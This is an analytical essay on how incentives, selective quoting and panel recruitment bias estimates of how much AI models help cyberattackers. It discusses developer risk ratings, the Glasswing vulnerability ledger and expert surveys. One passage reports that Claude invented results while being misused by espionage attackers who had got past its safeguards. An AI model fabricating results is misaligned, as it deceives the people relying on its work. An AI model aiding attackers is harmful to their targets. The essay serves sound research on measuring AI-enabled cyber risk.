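SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) quotes an example of how one false answer can distort a survey of losses. Researchers ask 5,000 people about their losses and apply the answers to a population of 200 million, so each reported dollar adds $40,000 to the national estimate. One person who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 adds $1 billion. If 50 real victims in the sample had lost $500 each, their losses would also add $1 billion, so the false claim would double the estimate.

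Nobody can report a negative loss, so no opposite mistake cancels the false claim. Surveys can also come out too low, because a few victims suffer most of the losses and a sample of 5,000 will often miss all of those victims. The total therefore depends heavily on whether the sample includes a victim with large losses or someone who exaggerates. In slides about the paper, Florêncio and Herley conclude that they have "no faith in any of these estimates".

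Commercial interest can distort the evidence even when every researcher is honest, because someone later chooses which survey to quote. Suppose five surveys, all conducted honestly, put annual losses at $1 billion, $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion and $40 billion. A vendor that quotes only the last reports a real result accurately but gives its customers a badly distorted impression of the losses. An expert with no stake in the answer may read the vendor's report and bring that mistaken impression to an uplift panel.

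### Why a developer might exaggerate or play down

AI developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much their models help attackers. Customers and investors want the most capable model, so a developer's claim that its model finds flaws human specialists missed is good advertising. But a high risk rating can delay a release and require the company to pay for safeguards.

These incentives don't necessarily cancel out, because they apply to different documents. A company could overstate a model's abilities in a launch announcement and understate its danger in a safety report. But claims of strong abilities and low danger can also be consistent, if the model is powerful and its safeguards work. Readers can check whether both documents are based on the same test results.

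OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical is more believable because it meant paying for monitoring and putting training jobs on hold. But the rating also showed customers that Astra was better at hacking than any other model OpenAI had built, so it wasn't purely against the company's interest.

Anthropic's November 2025 report on the Chinese espionage campaign has the same ambiguity. It was embarrassing because the attackers had used Anthropic's model Claude and got past its safeguards, but it also advertised Claude's capabilities and Anthropic's ability to catch people misusing it. Critics in the security industry complained that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces other defenders could use to look for the same attackers in their own networks, and some dismissed the report as marketing.

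The missing indicators are a good reason to be less confident in the claim, but they don't show that it was false. Anthropic may have had legal or security reasons to withhold them, and it also reported unflattering details, such as Claude inventing results that the attackers then had to check. Only Anthropic had the full records of what the attackers asked Claude to do, so outsiders argued about its motives, which could support either conclusion.

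The report's figure of 80% to 90% for Claude's share of the work isn't an uplift estimate either. If labour was the only limit, the same staff could in principle run five campaigns at once when people do 20% of the work, or ten when they do 10%. If the attackers were instead limited by the number of targets worth spying on, AI may only have made the same campaign cheaper.

### The argument over Glasswing

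Anthropic has published much more about Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026. The project gives companies and open-source groups access to Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and tracks some of them in a public ledger. At launch, it said it had identified thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who tracks exploited flaws, has used the ledger to check whether the claims were overhyped. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings by November 2 and that the ledger listed only 217 of them as fixed. In the previous two months, Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

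Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found them correct but selective. The dashboard also counts 629 flaws as "patched upstream". Anthropic defines these as reported flaws for which the software's maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Garrity had earlier noted 421 such flaws in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). This count rose by 208 between the two dates, while the ledger count that VulnCheck relied on rose by only 15.

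The fix rate also depends on what the fixes are divided by. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers.

| Fixes counted | Share of all 37,966 findings | Share of 5,087 reported flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| 629 "patched upstream" | 1.7% | 12.4% |

The right-hand column is the fairer measure of how useful the reports have been, because maintainers can't respond to a report they haven't received. The left-hand column is better for judging whether AI finds flaws faster than people can deal with them, and VulnCheck has a strong case on that question. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Journalists can confuse the two measures. *Anthropic's Glasswing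 Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) described 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13% of 5,276, but they are 92% of 5,276 and 13% of all the findings.

Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are genuine needs similar care. Cornelißen points out that the figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms checked, about 17% of the total. Anthropic also counts duplicates as genuine, along with flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. This partly answers VulnCheck's objection that the rate rose while duplicates accumulated.

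Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have had much worse results with Anthropic's reports. According to VulnCheck, they rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic now sends unchecked reports to some projects that ask for them, so curl's low rate doesn't refute the 94.2% figure, which is for checked findings. But 94.2% would be far too optimistic as an estimate of the chance that a new report is correct.

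VulnCheck also counted 442 publicly recorded flaws that credit Anthropic, up from 40 in April. Attackers had exploited two of them, compared with about six expected at the general rate of 1.4%. Garrity treats this as evidence against the "danger narrative", but it could equally mean that Glasswing is working, since its purpose is to get flaws fixed before attackers use them. The count also can't include flaws that criminals find with AI and keep secret, which matter more for uplift.

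VulnCheck sells data about which flaws attackers exploit, and Garrity's September post ends with an invitation to try its product. A customer who believes that AI is producing thousands of mostly harmless findings has a reason to buy help sorting them. But a customer frightened of Mythos might buy the same data, so it isn't obvious which conclusion would be better for business. Cornelißen, who pointed out VulnCheck's interest, runs his own AI-assisted flaw-finding project. He contrasts its record (80% of 120 findings fixed) with Anthropic's mass reporting.

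So the developer, its main critic and the person checking the critic all had something to sell or promote. Readers could still partly judge for themselves, because Anthropic had published a ledger whose entries anyone could count. But they can't count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, so the full benefit of Glasswing remains hard to judge.

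### Evaluators and researchers

Outside evaluators often need a developer's help to test a model before release or without its safeguards, so they may hesitate to publish results that could end their access. It would be reassuring to see evaluators publish results that were awkward for the developer, but such cases are hard to identify. Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra failed against fully hardened targets, which made the model look safer. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra solved its simulated company network every time, which made the model look more dangerous but also more impressive. OpenAI might not have minded either result. A government institute at least doesn't rely on developers for its budget.

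Organisations devoted to AI risk, such as SaferAI and GovAI, might find it harder to raise money for their next study if they concluded that AI hardly helps attackers. Their researchers also probably took the danger more seriously than average before they chose to work on it.

Their published work doesn't always lean towards alarm. In the worm survey, Halstead and Righetti of GovAI gave their respondents' direct estimates of damage less weight than methods that produced much lower figures. METR, which exists largely to study dangerous AI capabilities, published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down. SaferAI told readers not to base decisions on its exact numbers. These are only a few examples, but they are evidence against dismissing all such groups as paid to worry.

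Sceptics have interests too. A commentator known for exposing AI hype would be somewhat embarrassed to say that the hype had come true, and may be slow to notice if it does.

### Who accepts the invitation

Both SaferAI's panel and the worm survey used experts the organisers could easily reach, and most of the 43 people SaferAI approached said no. Those who accept may give different estimates than those who refuse would have given.

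Suppose an organiser invites 120 specialists, half of whom think AI will help attackers a great deal. If 30% of those believers accept, but only 10% of the sceptics do because the subject bores them, the panel will have 18 members who expect large uplift and six who don't. An evenly divided profession will seem to favour large uplift by three to one. The panel could instead have too few members who expect large uplift if the people who see the most AI-assisted attacks are too busy to take part.

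A bigger panel recruited the same way would have the same bias. A quick check would be to ask everyone who declines to join for a single estimate, such as how much AI increases the success rate of an ordinary ransomware gang. Someone who won't answer 400 questions might answer one, and a large gap between these estimates and the panel's would be a warning of bias.

Friends and colleagues also tend to share sources, so their errors go together. If *n* experts' errors all have the same spread, and each pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

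*n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

With nine experts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent experts is 1.8. Adding nine more people from the same circle raises it only to 1.9. Nobody knows the real correlation for an uplift panel, but it is unlikely to be close to zero among experts who read the same reports and attend the same workshops.

Some of the same people and organisations also worked on several studies that readers might otherwise treat as separate. Fritz worked on SaferAI's cyber risk paper and on the test of simulated experts that used the paper's panel as a standard. The Forecasting Research Institute helped to run the worm survey, and it ran the biology forecasts and the tournament used to judge superforecasters. This overlap is understandable because few organisations know how to do such work, but if one of them keeps making the same mistake, it could affect several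 results.

Safe Security's connections show that experts on methods can also have commercial ties. The company's *About Us* page lists joint research with MIT in 2018 on measuring cyber risk, seven years before the ransomware paper. The company also announced that Douglas Hubbard, whose book recommends calibration training for security teams, was joining its advisory board. In the announcement, Hubbard praised its approach and said that many competing products used disproven methods. Hubbard did not co-write the ransomware paper, and his advice on calibration may be sound. But he and MIT both had ties to Safe Security, so a buyer reassured by their names would have had less independent support for the company than it seemed.

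### Has anyone measured the effect?

No published study seems to have measured how much an expert's employer or funding changes their estimate of cyber uplift. The examples above show that people with a stake in the answer have made bad claims, but they don't show how often this happens or whether people without a stake do better.

Garrity's September figures come closest to a direct comparison. Among findings that both Anthropic's model, Claude, and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades and the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Garrity suspects that Anthropic gave Claude too generic a prompt. The maintainers also have more information than Claude about how people use their software, and they may have preferred not to call their own code critically flawed. The gap could come from either side's interests or only from a difference in knowledge.

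In METR's programming trial, by contrast, machine learning experts, who might want AI to look useful, overestimated the time it would save by almost exactly as much as economists did, so professional attachment to AI doesn't appear to explain the error. This comparison groups experts by field, though, and some of the economists may have had a stake in AI too.

A proper study would give vendor staff, AI company staff and independent researchers the same file of evidence and ask them the same questions. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups with 80% power takes about 63 people in each, far more than the cyber panels have had. The 272-person Delphi study on AI risks might be big enough for a first attempt, if its organisers recorded where people worked. A difference between groups wouldn't prove bias, because people at AI companies may know things that others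 don't.

### Getting the data without the slant

That last possibility is the best reason not to exclude experts with a stake in the answer. Incident responders, security vendors and AI developers see attacks that academics never see. Only a developer can search its own records for attackers using its model, and VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws is useful partly because the company pays people to maintain it. Beaumont could dispute the ransomware paper with confidence because he monitors the gangs himself. A panel that excluded everyone with a stake might include few people with recent experience of attacks.

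Organisers can often use such people's data without accepting their interpretation. They can ask a vendor how many incidents it recorded and how it classified them, then have someone else estimate the uplift. This would have helped with the ransomware paper, where the counts may have been accurate and the main problem was the label "AI-enabled".

The simplest precaution is for experts to disclose their employers, investments, consulting work and main funders, and for the study to publish these with the estimates. But the ransomware paper printed its authors' employers on the title page, and the 80% figure spread anyway. Disclosure gives a careful reader a reason to look more closely, though they still won't know from it how much to adjust the number.

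Mixed panels help if the members' biases run in opposite directions. Suppose the true multiplier is 2, vendor staff say 4 and developer staff say 1. With equal numbers of each, the geometric mean is 2. With two vendor employees for every developer employee, it rises to about 2.5. Organisers can't know the biases in advance, so they can't choose the mixture that would cancel them, but they can publish each group's median separately to show readers how far the result depends on the panel's makeup.

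Scored questions reveal errors whatever their cause, and organisers could compare the scores by affiliation. But they would have to avoid questions that a panel member's employer can influence. A VulnCheck employee shouldn't forecast the length of VulnCheck's list, and an OpenAI employee shouldn't forecast OpenAI's next risk rating. Scoring is also better at exposing ignorance than self-interest, because someone who wants to exaggerate uplift can answer the scored questions honestly, earn a good record, and then exaggerate on the question that nobody can check.

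Access to raw incident records would do the most to correct experts' partial views of attacks. Vendors, insurers and police could pool anonymised records, including those of failed attacks, and draw a random sample. Two reviewers with no link to the organisations that supplied the records would separately mark each case as showing clear evidence of AI use, evidence against it, or not enough evidence to tell. A sample of 200 would give the share of cases with clear evidence of AI use to within about seven percentage points, and readers could see how many cases lacked enough evidence to tell.

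That category would probably be large, because a well-written phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and victims often don't want to share the records that could show which it was. Reviewers would still have to guess what each gang would have managed without AI, but they would at least be working from the same cases, and other people could judge disputed ones for themselves.
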